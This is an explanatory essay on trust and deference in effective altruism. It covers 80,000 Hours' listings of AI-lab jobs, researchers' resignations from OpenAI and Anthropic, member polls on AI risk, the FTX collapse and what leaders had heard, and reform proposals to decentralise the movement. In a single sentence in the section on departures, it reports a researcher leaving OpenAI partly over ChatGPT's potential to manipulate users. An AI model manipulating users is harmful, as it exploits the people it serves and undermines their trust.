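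Another commenter asked what advertising a job at such a famous company could achieve. The commenter argued that someone who learns only from 80,000 Hours that OpenAI is hiring probably knows too little to do any good there, while someone who already knows about the job but is unsure may apply because 80,000 Hours appears to approve. This leaves out people who know the company well but miss a particular vacancy. Still, an unsure person who applies for that reason is trusting 80,000 Hours' judgment, which is the effect Barnes said he didn't intend.

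One commenter proposed splitting the job board into a list of jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a longer list of jobs that might do good. He expected a survey to find that more than 10 percent of users took a listing as a partial endorsement, and said he would change his mind if it didn't, but nobody appears to have run one. Another participant disliked treating readers as unsophisticated. He wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend the jobs it judged most useful, all things considered, and to say plainly when an employer might threaten its staff or lead them to do harm.

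The critics were right about how readers were likely to take the listings. An organisation that describes jobs as handpicked can't expect people to treat them as a neutral directory. Barnes has also made decisions about whole organisations. He wrote that after reading some news about the charity funding platform Manifund, he took down its vacancies without announcing it. That may have been the right decision, but if the board sometimes removes an organisation because of its conduct, readers can reasonably assume that those still listed have passed some test.

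### What the boards list now

80,000 Hours still links from its review to a list of jobs at frontier AI companies. One of the job board's staff has told another critic that its policy is not to post jobs there that advance capabilities, which reverses the position Hilton defended in February 2024. Barnes said in 2024 that vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind carried a note linking to the review. During the dispute he also updated the job board's general disclaimer, after admitting he had neglected it. Raemon considered the new wording an improvement but far too weak, and another reader couldn't find the disclaimer at all. 80,000 Hours still described the jobs as handpicked in August 2026.

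In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the board only accepts jobs above a certain level of expected impact, partly because this shows readers which options the organisation thinks are best. The critics had said that readers already took a listing to mean something close to this. The board's manager made the decision himself after consulting colleagues, conceded that they could be wrong, and directed readers to other boards. He also reported that about 88 percent of users since the previous year had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. This shows what interests the board's users, but they could choose only from the jobs it listed.

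The effect of a listing can spread to other sites. The movement's main website has an *Opportunities Board* that takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another careers adviser. In June 2026 the board advertised a job at OpenAI forecasting catastrophic risks from its models, with a salary of $325,000. In July it advertised another OpenAI job, leading work on emerging risks. It labelled both as offering "direct high impact". Both look like the sort of job that Barnes chose to keep. But a reader who finds the same vacancy on two boards may think two organisations have assessed it, when one may have copied the other.

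### Who has left, and what members think

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best-known recent case of someone deciding he shouldn't work there. Coxon had joined from OpenAI earlier that year and specialised in training new models on very large amounts of data, which is close to the work that 80,000 Hours thinks speeds up AI the most. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

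Coxon was describing the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. In *The Singularity Paradox*, a commentary on the resignation, Alberto points out that people founded several AI companies, one after another, because they didn't trust the existing ones to win. Each founder could say that someone worse would otherwise lead, and together they produced the race they all feared.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't on track to find one, although he considered the risk from present models low. Both men had inside knowledge and agreed that AI might kill everyone, but they made opposite choices about working there, so a newcomer who trusts them both about the danger still has to decide whether to take a job there.

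Other departures are weaker evidence. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February, warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Alberto believes many more have left the industry quietly for Coxon's reasons, but offers no count. Public resignations can't show how often joining works out badly, because people who are content in their jobs or whose worries have faded rarely announce it.

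Polls on the EA Forum give a rough idea of what members consider acceptable. Of 27 people who voted in a poll on personal conduct, 67 to 74 percent thought it was fine to work at an AI lab in some capacity. About half of these accepted capabilities work and the rest only safety work, so the median respondent accepted safety work at a lab. In a companion poll with 39 votes, 13 percent thought nobody should ever build human-level AI, 26 percent wanted some kind of pause now, and another 21 percent would want one if a particular event occurred or a threshold was crossed.

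Many respondents therefore seem to have supported a pause while accepting that people could work for the companies it would stop. The organiser suggested this might be because one poll asked what would be best for the world and the other asked what a person is allowed to do. The positions are also compatible, since someone can want a company to stop and still want good safety researchers there until it does.

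The median respondent put the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life at 15 percent, but thought even a 1 percent chance of doom would make it unacceptable to develop human-level AI. These answers are harder to reconcile with accepting capabilities work. Only a handful of people answered some of these questions, and not everyone meant the same thing by "doom". With 27 self-selected voters, even the main result could be off by 17 percentage points through chance alone. The polls also had no question about how people had reached their views, so some who approved of safety jobs at AI labs may have been repeating 80,000 Hours' advice.

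## What the FTX collapse showed about reliance on trusted people

In 2022 many effective altruists relied on a few leaders' judgement of Sam Bankman-Fried's character, much as people who follow 80,000 Hours' advice rely on its judgement about jobs. Bankman-Fried ran the crypto exchange FTX and had promised to give away about 99 percent of his wealth. FTX failed that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

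### The endorsements and the Future Fund

William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2013 and persuaded him to take a well-paid finance job and donate his earnings. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!", according to text messages quoted in TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*.

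MacAskill also praised Bankman-Fried in public for being vegan and driving a Corolla, though he had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine flatmates. *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) recalls that he asked the FTX executive Nishad Singh why the group lived there. Singh said that almost nowhere else on the islands was secure and attractive enough to bring staff over from the United States. MacAskill found this credible, but he had checked only with Singh, a close colleague of Bankman-Fried's who later pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

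Bankman-Fried gave mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which the philosopher Nick Beckstead led and MacAskill advised. In under nine months it gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes. About a fifth of this, $33 million, went to three organisations connected with MacAskill: the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Longview Philanthropy and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. When FTX failed, five people, including MacAskill, signed the resignation letter *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. The fund's grants averaged $32 million per signatory, though it also let outside "regranters" choose some recipients.

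Dozens of projects then couldn't use money they had received or been promised. The bankruptcy estate could try to reclaim even money that projects had already received, to repay FTX's creditors. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* noted that some recipients returned their grants voluntarily, and that several of the largest were bioscience firms with no clear link to effective altruism. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of CEA and 80,000 Hours, repaid $26.8 million, everything its two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

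### The 2018 split and the warnings

Some leaders had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried four years before FTX collapsed. In autumn 2017 he founded the trading firm Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of CEA. They planned to donate half the profits, and most of the early staff were effective altruists. The movement's donors also supplied the early capital. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

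Within months the managers rebelled. One engineer, Naia Bouscal, told TIME that they didn't know how much money the firm had. In April 2018 four executives asked Bankman-Fried to accept a buyout and resign. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would lie for his own gain. He refused to go, so the four left, along with about half of the 30 staff.

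The split itself is well established. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, West (2023) confirms that about half the employees quit, including himself, and says he considered Alameda a failure at the time. Fortune (2022) reports that Mac Aulay has said publicly that she left partly over "risk management and business ethics". Alexander Pack, an investor, told Fortune that Alameda had lost about $15 million through trading errors and that its executives took months to open up about the losses.

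What the movement's leaders heard about the split is less certain. Citing four people who knew of the conversations, TIME reported in March 2023 that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried. Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation then under way, and Karnofsky didn't respond. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had earlier reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations against him that year but, according to its source, took no action.

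MacAskill gave his own account in April 2024, in his Forum post and on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal* (2024). It differs from what TIME's sources said:

| Question | TIME's sources | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| When did he hear of the dispute? | In the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation and the months after it | Only afterwards |
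| What did people complain about? | Dishonesty, a broken promise about ownership, unethical conduct and relationships with subordinates | Recklessness, poor management and a wish to double down rather than accept lower returns |
| How did he react? | He took Bankman-Fried's side and dismissed concerns as "rumor" | He had no view about who was more in the right |
| Did he threaten Mac Aulay? | Bouscal says he "basically" did | They had a heated talk about a different issue, and she doesn't think he meant to intimidate her |
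| Why did Bankman-Fried leave CEA's board in 2019? | Leaders had been debating whether he should stay | CEA was reforming the board, and he agreed to step down |

Bouscal didn't hear the disputed conversation; she was waiting at an airport with Mac Aulay, who was on the phone. One Forum commenter found it hard to believe that the conversation had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried, while another distrusted some of the people who had left Alameda. MacAskill asked several former employees and investors to check most of his account of the split, and they told him it was accurate. Even by his own account, MacAskill knew that several people who had worked with Bankman-Fried considered him reckless.

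According to The New Yorker, a later warning came in July 2022, when someone told a private Slack group of effective altruist leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a possible crime. A member of the group recalled "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill said he didn't remember seeing the message.

Nobody has alleged that the movement's leaders committed crimes. None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 say they warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019, after the split.

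### What the investigation published

Soon after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It finished in September 2023, and that December Effective Ventures published one conclusion in *EV updates*: Mintz had found no evidence that any Effective Ventures employees, project leaders or trustees knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, pointed out that the evidence at trial supported this, since three executives who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

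Effective Ventures withheld everything else to protect people who spoke in confidence and to preserve legal privilege. It accepted that knowledge of the crime "isn't the only concern". The public therefore doesn't know what Mintz learned about the 2018 warnings, what trustees did about them, or how carefully anyone checked FTX before accepting its money. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, the organisation's leadership later acknowledged mistakes that had hurt the community.

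The investigation also delayed MacAskill's account. He had a post ready in March 2023, but Mintz objected that it could influence other witnesses, so MacAskill didn't speak at length until 17 months after the collapse. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from Effective Ventures' board over its handling of FTX, called for an outside investigation with public findings.

Britain's charity regulator found that Effective Ventures had acted diligently after the collapse and had kept two trustees with FTX connections out of decisions about the bankruptcy, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse*. But the regulator also found a "lack of clarity" about when those trustees were acting for the charity and when they were acting for the FTX Foundation. When the same people advise a donor and oversee a charity that the donor funds, it is hard to tell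 who is responsible for checking whom.

### Why the warnings lost their force

The people who left Alameda had expected it to fail. When Alameda and FTX appeared to thrive, and firms such as Sequoia and BlackRock invested, MacAskill concluded that the critics had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some critics thought so too. One wrote that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" and that before the collapse he would have called Bankman-Fried miserable to work under, but not obviously worse than other successful businesspeople.

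People who had heard complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried were right to revise their opinion of his ability when his business succeeded, but that success was very weak evidence of his honesty. A dishonest founder can look just as successful as an honest one until somebody examines the accounts. The same people had complained about his competence and his character, so when the complaints about competence seemed wrong, listeners discounted the ones about character as well.

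People were reassured by others who seemed better placed to know. MacAskill asked the investor most closely involved in the dispute, who saw no need for Bankman-Fried to leave CEA's board. MacAskill also noticed that former critics were now advising the Future Fund, accepting its grants or trading on FTX. In November 2021, one Forum commenter put the annual risk of FTX customers losing money at 10 percent, expecting hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. By March 2022 he had cut this to 5 percent, citing Sequoia's investment, an audit and FTX's survival of a market crash. He later lost some of his own savings.

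Another commenter thought that MacAskill and the Future Fund's junior staff had deferred to Beckstead, who had long experience in grantmaking. Readers of *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill's post after the collapse, asked what checks the fund's team had made before joining. Someone else had taken concerns to CEA's community health team, but that team was short of staff and dealt mainly with problems between people. When a commenter suggested that nobody had seen it as their job to check Bankman-Fried, some replied that it had been Beckstead's job or the community health team's, while another argued that checking businesses was outside the movement's scope.

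The commenter who lost savings had also told one person about reckless spending and risky business practices at FTX, and later found that the person had forgotten most of it. Other people were busy or afraid to share sensitive information. He suspected that little of this reached MacAskill, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. A leader who praises someone publicly may hear less criticism of that person. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's closeness to MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work for effective altruist organisations from speaking out.

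Outsiders saw MacAskill's praise, Beckstead's decision to run the fund, and the researchers who took its money. These could easily look like independent judgements, as in an information cascade, although the people involved knew and relied on one another. How the endorsements looked to others is an inference, since nobody appears to have asked grantees how they interpreted them.

One commenter argued that former critics' renewed ties to FTX prove nothing about what they thought of Bankman-Fried, because those ties brought them closer to a rich donor. That is a fair point about people who accepted grants, but some former Alameda staff kept much of their savings on the exchange, which they are very unlikely to have done if they expected to be robbed.

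### Whether this was ordinary fraud

Good evidence supports the main rival explanation, that Bankman-Fried was a skilled fraudster who also fooled professionals with more access than any philosopher had. In March 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1.3 percent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. FTX's bankruptcy examiner found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading law firm that had worked for the company, knew of the fraud, according to ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*.

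Even someone who took the 2018 complaints seriously would probably not have predicted the collapse. Suppose they started from the Metaculus figure of 1.3 percent and thought such complaints were five times as common about founders whose companies later lose customers' money as about other founders. Their estimate would have risen to about 6 percent, so they would still have expected FTX to survive.

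Leaders didn't need to predict a fraud to be more careful about what they said. A 6 percent risk is a good reason not to vouch for someone without qualification. MacAskill could have told Musk that Bankman-Fried seemed devoted to good causes but that half the staff of his first company had walked out. MacAskill later wrote that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. Anyone about to help give away a company's money can ask whether it has a chief financial officer, and can understand the answer without being an expert in crypto.

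Professional investors' failure to detect the fraud also excuses effective altruists less than it first appears to. A venture capital firm makes many investments and can survive losing one, so it may gain more by investing early than by checking thoroughly. MacAskill now says that people shouldn't rely on such firms to detect fraud, because detecting it often isn't in the firms' interest. Effective altruists, by contrast, had a lot to lose from a scandal involving their most famous donor. They also had access, through Alameda's former staff, to unflattering accounts of his character that few outside investors are likely to have heard in such detail.

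One Forum commenter argued that effective altruism had contributed to the fraud by supplying FTX with staff, money and a way of reasoning that could excuse it. The movement did help launch Bankman-Fried's career. It is much harder to show whether its ideas influenced his decision to take customers' money, and many people commit financial fraud without holding those ideas.

Ordinary fraud explains why the movement's leaders didn't detect the theft, but not why they endorsed Sam Bankman-Fried so warmly after hearing complaints about how he ran his first company.

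### Trust after the collapse

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed members with CEA in December 2022. According to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 1,312 people answered the questions about FTX:

- 31 percent had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting staff of FTX and Alameda.
- 48 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the leaders of its central organisations, such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.
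- 25 percent said it had given them concerns about the movement's principles.

More engaged members were less worried than others about the principles but more worried about the leaders. Large majorities still tended to trust each of the three organisations.

Members rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the FTX crisis. Rethink Priorities called the fall significant but small. A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* considered it very large for that kind of scale and thought the loss of trust in leaders should prompt action.

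The next survey, a year later, had only 398 respondents. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* put average satisfaction at 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also fallen, while the change for 80,000 Hours was too small to be sure of. About 41 percent agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership", and 22 percent disagreed. FTX was only one cause of discontent. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 20 percent called leadership a very important reason and 13 percent named FTX.

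In the full 2024 EA Survey, average satisfaction was 7.11, close to the 7.16 in the 2022 survey, which 3,567 people completed. The 2022 average combines answers from before and after the collapse, so the similar figures don't establish that satisfaction recovered. New members also raise the average. People who joined in 2024 gave an average of 7.55, compared with 6.25 among those who joined before 2010. The most disappointed members may have left and stopped answering surveys.

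Satisfaction is also a poor measure of deference. Someone can be satisfied with the community while trusting its leaders less, or lose trust in MacAskill and start following somebody else just as closely. None of these surveys measured how much people relied on others' judgement before and after FTX.

### What follows for AI strategy

The FTX collapse is very weak evidence that effective altruists are wrong about AI. Judging whether a friend is honest takes different knowledge from forecasting how quickly AI will improve, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other. Errors in the two also need different remedies. Having more researchers work separately can improve a forecast, but asking more of a deceiver's friends about him helps far less, because he may have told them all the same story.

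The case is more relevant to decisions that depend on trusting someone's character. Investors and staff who backed Anthropic because its founders seemed careful made that kind of decision, as did people who relied on Dario Amodei's private assurances about the frontier. The case shows how little a good reputation among friends can prove, since MacAskill had heard only that Singh was kind, thoughtful and honest. Nothing in the fraud case suggests that Anthropic's founders are dishonest, and FTX's investment in the company doesn't make them so.

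MacAskill concluded that calling a company's leaders "good people" can't make up for weak oversight, and wrote that he had AI companies particularly in mind. He added that recent events had shown how hard it is to design governance that restrains leaders. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it, but he returned within days.

Four people could hide the misuse of FTX's deposits. An AI company may be easier to check in this respect, because a decision to weaken a safety test usually involves many engineers and managers, any of whom might object or tell someone outside the company. Their involvement is a safeguard only if they are free to speak and someone is willing to listen.

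Many arguments about AI strategy depend on assumptions about people as well as technology. The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier assumes that useful research needs the most advanced models and that the company's leaders will stop when continuing becomes too dangerous. The FTX collapse has no bearing on the first assumption, but it gives even people who accept that assumption a reason to ask who could make the leaders stop if they were less careful than their friends believed.

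## Proposals to decentralise effective altruism, and what came of them

Before FTX failed, some members argued that effective altruism placed too much trust in a few people. After the collapse they found a larger audience, and within months members had published long lists of reforms. Most of these would reduce centralisation, the degree to which a few people or bodies control a movement's money, decisions, information and public voice. In a centralised movement, members have little choice about whom to rely on, and a leader's mistake affects more of them.

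### Cremer's list and essay

In February 2022, nine months before the collapse, Carla Zoe Cremer spent an hour in William MacAskill's office in Oxford arguing for limits on the power of leaders and donors. She also circulated a list, *EA Structural Reforms*, among funders who had said they wanted to support criticism of the movement. The ideas she was surest of included:

- **Whistleblower protection.** People who reveal information in the public interest would get legal, financial and social support, so that warnings don't stay private.
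- **Less reliance on EA money.** Each organisation would cut its dependence on EA funders by 50 percent within five years. It would then have to convince outsiders that its work was good.
- **Disclosure.** Organisations would list their sources of money, and grantmakers would report conflicts of interest in detail.
- **Collective funding decisions.** Within five years, groups that included experts and randomly chosen members would decide on grants, so that one grantmaker's error would do less damage.
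- **A yearly forum of concerns.** Members would vote on their worries about central organisations, and one of these organisations would promise in advance to address the most popular.
- **Public disagreement.** Conferences would replace friendly interviews with leaders by debates, some of them with little-known members.

Cremer wanted to start with small pots of money in a safe cause area and distribute each pot by a different method. Meanwhile, a random sample of members would review the decisions of an existing grant committee. Each method would begin with a public exchange of arguments and end with a vote. One option was quadratic voting, in which a person can cast several votes for one project, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last. One vote takes one credit, two take four in total and three take nine, so people can show how strongly they feel without easily dominating the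 result.

A second list, of ideas she thought needed more research, included democratic control of strategy and hiring, and a "counter foundation" that would pay for investigative journalism about EA and other philanthropies. She didn't give her reasons for individual reforms, but offered to write them up if funders showed enough interest. Leaving them out was understandable for an unpaid critic, but it made the list easier to set aside.

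Cremer took her case to the public in January 2023 with a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023), which argued that institutions should restrain risk-taking because good intentions can't. She blamed effective altruists for failing to build an environment "in which they could be wrong safely", rather than for misjudging Sam Bankman-Fried.

The essay describes deference as part of the problem. Cremer wrote that members often followed senior figures out of modesty or fear of sounding stupid, and assumed that the movement's best minds had worked out the details. She also described a draft scoring system leaked to her from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2019. It rated people partly on IQ and on being "value-aligned", and gave low scores to those working on poverty or climate change. Its creator told her that CEA had dropped the idea. The draft is weak evidence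 of how CEA treated people, but it shows that some of its staff thought agreement with the movement should be measured and rewarded.

Cremer had met Bankman-Fried. In 2018 a senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency for the movement, and she flew to Oxford for a trial at Alameda. She disliked the atmosphere and didn't pursue the job.

Cremer wanted the movement to test different ways of making group decisions. Student groups would hold online deliberations, 80,000 Hours would host a wiki where experts could post anonymous, fact-checked advice about jobs, and Open Philanthropy would fund a research centre to compare the results. She cited hundreds of successful experiments with inclusive decision-making, including work in Taiwan. Many such experiments concern public policy, where ordinary participants know a great deal about their own needs, so they are weaker evidence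 about whether a random member of the movement can judge a research proposal on AI.

By her own account she persuaded nobody in charge. MacAskill told her that opinion among the leaders was quite diverse.

### *Doing EA Better*

In January 2023, shortly before Cremer's essay appeared, about ten anonymous members calling themselves ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before FTX collapsed. They argued that effective altruists work hard at correcting their individual biases but neglect how a group's membership and structure affect its judgement. They borrowed many of Cremer's proposals, added dozens of their own, and set deadlines for some of them:

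| Deadline | Main demands |
|---|---|
| July 2023 (6 months) | Publish all funding sources, protect whistleblowers, and commission outside evaluations of grantmaking |
| January 2024 (12 months) | Start regular independent audits, and give members a democratic way to change institutions' constitutions |
| January 2026 (3 years) | Break up the largest funders, and decide strategy, funding and hiring policy democratically |
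| January 2028 (5 years) | Make funding decisions collectively, and halve reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires |

Some of their other ideas were more original. They proposed removing the worst applications and then awarding some grants by lottery. Applicants gain little by guessing a funder's opinions if the final choice is random. They also proposed barring funders from hiring researchers they had recently supported, and barring a funder's staff from joining organisations it had funded, for about five years in each case. They were worried about grants between friends, and pointed out that in 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, disclosed several grants to its grantmakers' housemates and friends.

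The five-year gap would reduce favouritism, but it would have a considerable drawback in AI safety, where so few people can seriously evaluate grants that excluding recent grantees would give the remaining evaluators even more influence.

One reader complained that the proposals contradicted each other. They included hiring more people from outside effective altruism and letting staff run organisations democratically. An organisation that did both might soon stop being an effective altruist one. Another reader replied that the list was preliminary, meant for discussion, and came with a request for objections. That is true, but a six-month deadline leaves little time for discussion.

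Others tried to make the debate more practical. In December 2022 the Forum thread *What specific changes should we as a community make* (2022) asked members to vote on short proposals. An anonymous whistleblowing line scored 58 points. Jason (2023), in *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, argued that many proposals about governance and power were too vague to be useful, and suggested raising a modest sum to pay for proper designs. This was a sensible response to Cremer's difficulty, since someone would have been paid to work out the details.

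### MacAskill's components of centralisation

MacAskill published his own analysis in 2023. He thought the movement had "the worst of both worlds". Outsiders and many members saw it as a single body, so one organisation's mistakes hurt everyone's reputation, but it lacked the clear responsibilities and close coordination that a single body would have. Members might also notice a problem and do nothing because they assumed somebody in charge was handling it.

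He broke centralisation into five components:

| Component | What it asks | His rating of EA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | Do a few people determine what the group does? | In the middle |
| Ownership | Does anybody legally own the name or ideas? | Very decentralised |
| Group membership | How hard is it to join or leave, and who decides? | Fairly decentralised |
| Information flow | Does information move only from leaders to members? | Fairly decentralised |
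| Culture | Do people feel free to act on their own views? | In the middle |

MacAskill then distinguished three ways one person's view can decide what another does. Under authority, people obey because they would face consequences if they didn't, as an employee might. Under deference, they trust the other person's judgement, perhaps without knowing the reasons. Under persuasion, the reasons convince them. He thought that authority was rare in the movement, and that deference and persuasion were both common. He wanted more persuasion and less deference, but accepted that dividing intellectual work makes some deference unavoidable.

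According to MacAskill's description of the movement, Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 percent of the money for building it, and anyone who wanted to run a movement-building project on $1 million a year or more probably needed its support. Effective Ventures housed most of this work. About 30 senior people usually attended an annual private forum. MacAskill named 17 senior figures, himself included, all of whom had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior posts at Effective Ventures.

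Even so, MacAskill compared the movement to a "do-ocracy", in which whoever wants something done does it. Nobody owned the name "effective altruism" or had the job of making the whole movement succeed. Two members who thought CEA was serving some student groups badly had set up a rival project, and Open Philanthropy funded it. MacAskill warned that demands for "EA" to do something would rarely lead to action unless they named a person or organisation to do it. Much of *Doing EA Better* is addressed to "EA institutions" in general.

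MacAskill saw good arguments for and against centralisation. A central body can deal with people who behave badly, protect dangerous information and stop harmful projects. It is also easier to decentralise later than to centralise later. On the other hand, separate organisations know their own circumstances, compete to do better and don't all fail at once. He was especially worried that a movement could become fixed on its founders' views. He had heard, for example, that climate economists relied on one kind of model for so long because William Nordhaus, the first economist to do major work on the subject, had started with it.

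On balance he favoured somewhat more decentralisation, largely because he doubted that anyone could make a more centralised movement work. His suggestions were much milder than those of Cremer or ConcernedEAs:

- Projects could leave Effective Ventures and become separate legal bodies. He expected about half to do so within a year or two.
- The movement could recruit more large donors, and one of them could start a regranting programme, which gives other people money to distribute.
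- CEA could change its name or split up, and the EA Forum could drop "EA" from its title, although he was unsure about these ideas.
- More people could represent the movement in public. He planned to stop giving opening and closing talks at its conferences for a while, and to leave the board of Effective Ventures' British charity when it had enough people.
- Members could praise those who reach unusual conclusions, provided their projects do no harm.

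He also wanted some shared services, such as a guide to the movement's organisations and a team to watch for major risks to it. His model was academic philosophy, where individuals who saw a need started the main job board, encyclopaedia and rankings, and nobody has to use them.

None of these suggestions would give members a vote. They would reduce MacAskill's own prominence and perhaps the number of people who deferred to him, but they would leave Open Philanthropy free to decide what to fund.

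### Plant's reply

Michael Plant, a philosopher who works on measuring happiness, thought MacAskill had described a highly centralised movement and then denied that it was one. He said that one organisation supplied most of the money, another ran the central structures, and all the senior figures came from one or the other. Members elected none of these figures. As a rough guess, Plant gave the movement about eight out of ten for centralisation, and the environmental and feminist movements two or three.

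Plant distinguished legal control from actual power. He argued that nobody legally runs effective altruism, but that people who attend an invitation-only meeting once called the Leaders' Forum shouldn't be surprised if others think they are in charge. He also used MacAskill's example of the American Philosophical Association to argue against him. The association doesn't control most of the money in philosophy and, as Plant understood it, its paying members elect its leaders. If it handed out 70 percent of grants and nobody elected its officials, Plant argued, philosophers would call their field very centralised.

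A commenter objected that money isn't everything, since organisations plan their own work and the main funder seldom interferes. The commenter added that many decentralised communities, such as open-source programmers, have no elections. Plant had also overstated MacAskill's 70 percent figure by applying it to "all the money", when it referred to money for building the movement.

Plant was right on the point that matters most for deference, which is that a funder doesn't need to give orders to influence an organisation that couldn't survive without it. But his remedy of elections addresses a different problem from the wider remedy of more funders, because a movement could elect its leaders and still depend on one foundation.

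Members of Effective Altruism Norway pay an annual fee, elect the board and vote on requests that the board must consider. They can take problems to elected community representatives, who may hold no other position in the organisation. But a former director said that the fees roughly covered the cost of the annual meeting, private donors paid the director's salary, and a CEA grant provided most of the remaining money.

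### Objections and possible experiments

**Members may judge badly.** ConcernedEAs claimed that one experienced person and three less experienced people would probably reach better answers together than the experienced person alone. That depends on how often the less experienced people are right. Suppose the experienced person is right 80 percent of the time, all four vote independently, and the experienced person breaks ties. The group is then right 85 percent of the time if the others are each right 70 percent of the time, but only 79 percent if they are each right 60 percent of the time. They each need to be right about 61 percent of the time for the vote to help.

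Discussion could raise those figures, since novices can learn from the expert's reasons and sometimes spot a mistake. It could also make everyone repeat the expert's view. Cremer's combination of discussion, expert advice and random selection is therefore better than polling whoever turns up, but participants would still need to write down their first judgement before hearing anyone else's.

Some members also worried that the people who joined an association and voted might be those who most enjoyed the social side. These voters could favour events for themselves over help for poor people, animals or future generations, who have no vote. Supporters answered that unelected leaders can be selfish too, and that members could at least remove elected ones. One supporter admitted that voting would slow everything down. If the movement was right to shift its attention towards the long-term future,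 a long debate about the shift could have been very harmful.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna own their fortune, so members can vote on how it is spent only if the couple agree. ConcernedEAs wanted donors to place a large share of their wealth in trusts that EA bodies controlled, but a donor who dislikes the likely decisions can refuse. ConcernedEAs also suggested a referendum on decisions as large as helping to buy Twitter. Such a vote might have discouraged MacAskill from introducing Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, but it couldn't have stopped Bankman-Fried from making an offer.

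Donors have also chosen to support experiments such as the donor lottery. Ten people might each put in $10,000, and a random draw decides which of them directs the whole $100,000. Everyone still directs $10,000 on average, but the winner has good reason to spend weeks on research that would hardly be worthwhile for the smaller sum. Effective altruists have run such lotteries since 2016. They move a decision away from professional grantmakers, although a winner who lacks confidence can still give the money to a fund.

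Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people. Before its collapse, the FTX Future Fund gave budgets to outside regranters. ConcernedEAs pointed out that the fund chose these regranters itself, mostly from people with conventional EA views, and still had to approve their grants. Under those conditions, regranting mainly helps a funder find more projects. It adds separate judgements only if the regranters disagree with the funder and can act on that disagreement. The charity funding platform Manifund started its own regranting programme in 2023.

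Community votes are easy to try on a small scale. In late 2023 the EA Forum let its users vote on how to divide a donation fund. A vote like this shows which charities users prefer, but not whether their choices do more good than a grantmaker's.

Finding out whether a new method picks better projects than a normal committee would take a lot of grants. If half of the committee's grants succeed and 60 percent of the new method's do, researchers would need nearly 400 grants under each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need judges who didn't know which method had picked which project. Cremer's small pots of money could reveal practical problems, such as voters who don't read the proposals, but they probably couldn't show which method is more accurate.

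**Coordination prevents harm.** Having more funders makes a bad grant more likely, because only one of them has to misjudge a project (the unilateralist's curse), but it also makes them much less likely to miss a good one. Several independent funders are clearly preferable for a small research grant that wastes money at worst, but they should consult one another before funding research that could help someone build a pathogen.

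**A members' assembly would very probably have missed the fraud at FTX, as professional investors did.** Cremer admitted that standard safeguards aren't enough, since Enron had thorough rules on conflicts of interest and evaded them. She thought rewards for whistleblowers and more openness would have let more people learn of the warning signs. They might have, but the people who complained about Bankman-Fried in 2018 didn't know of a crime.

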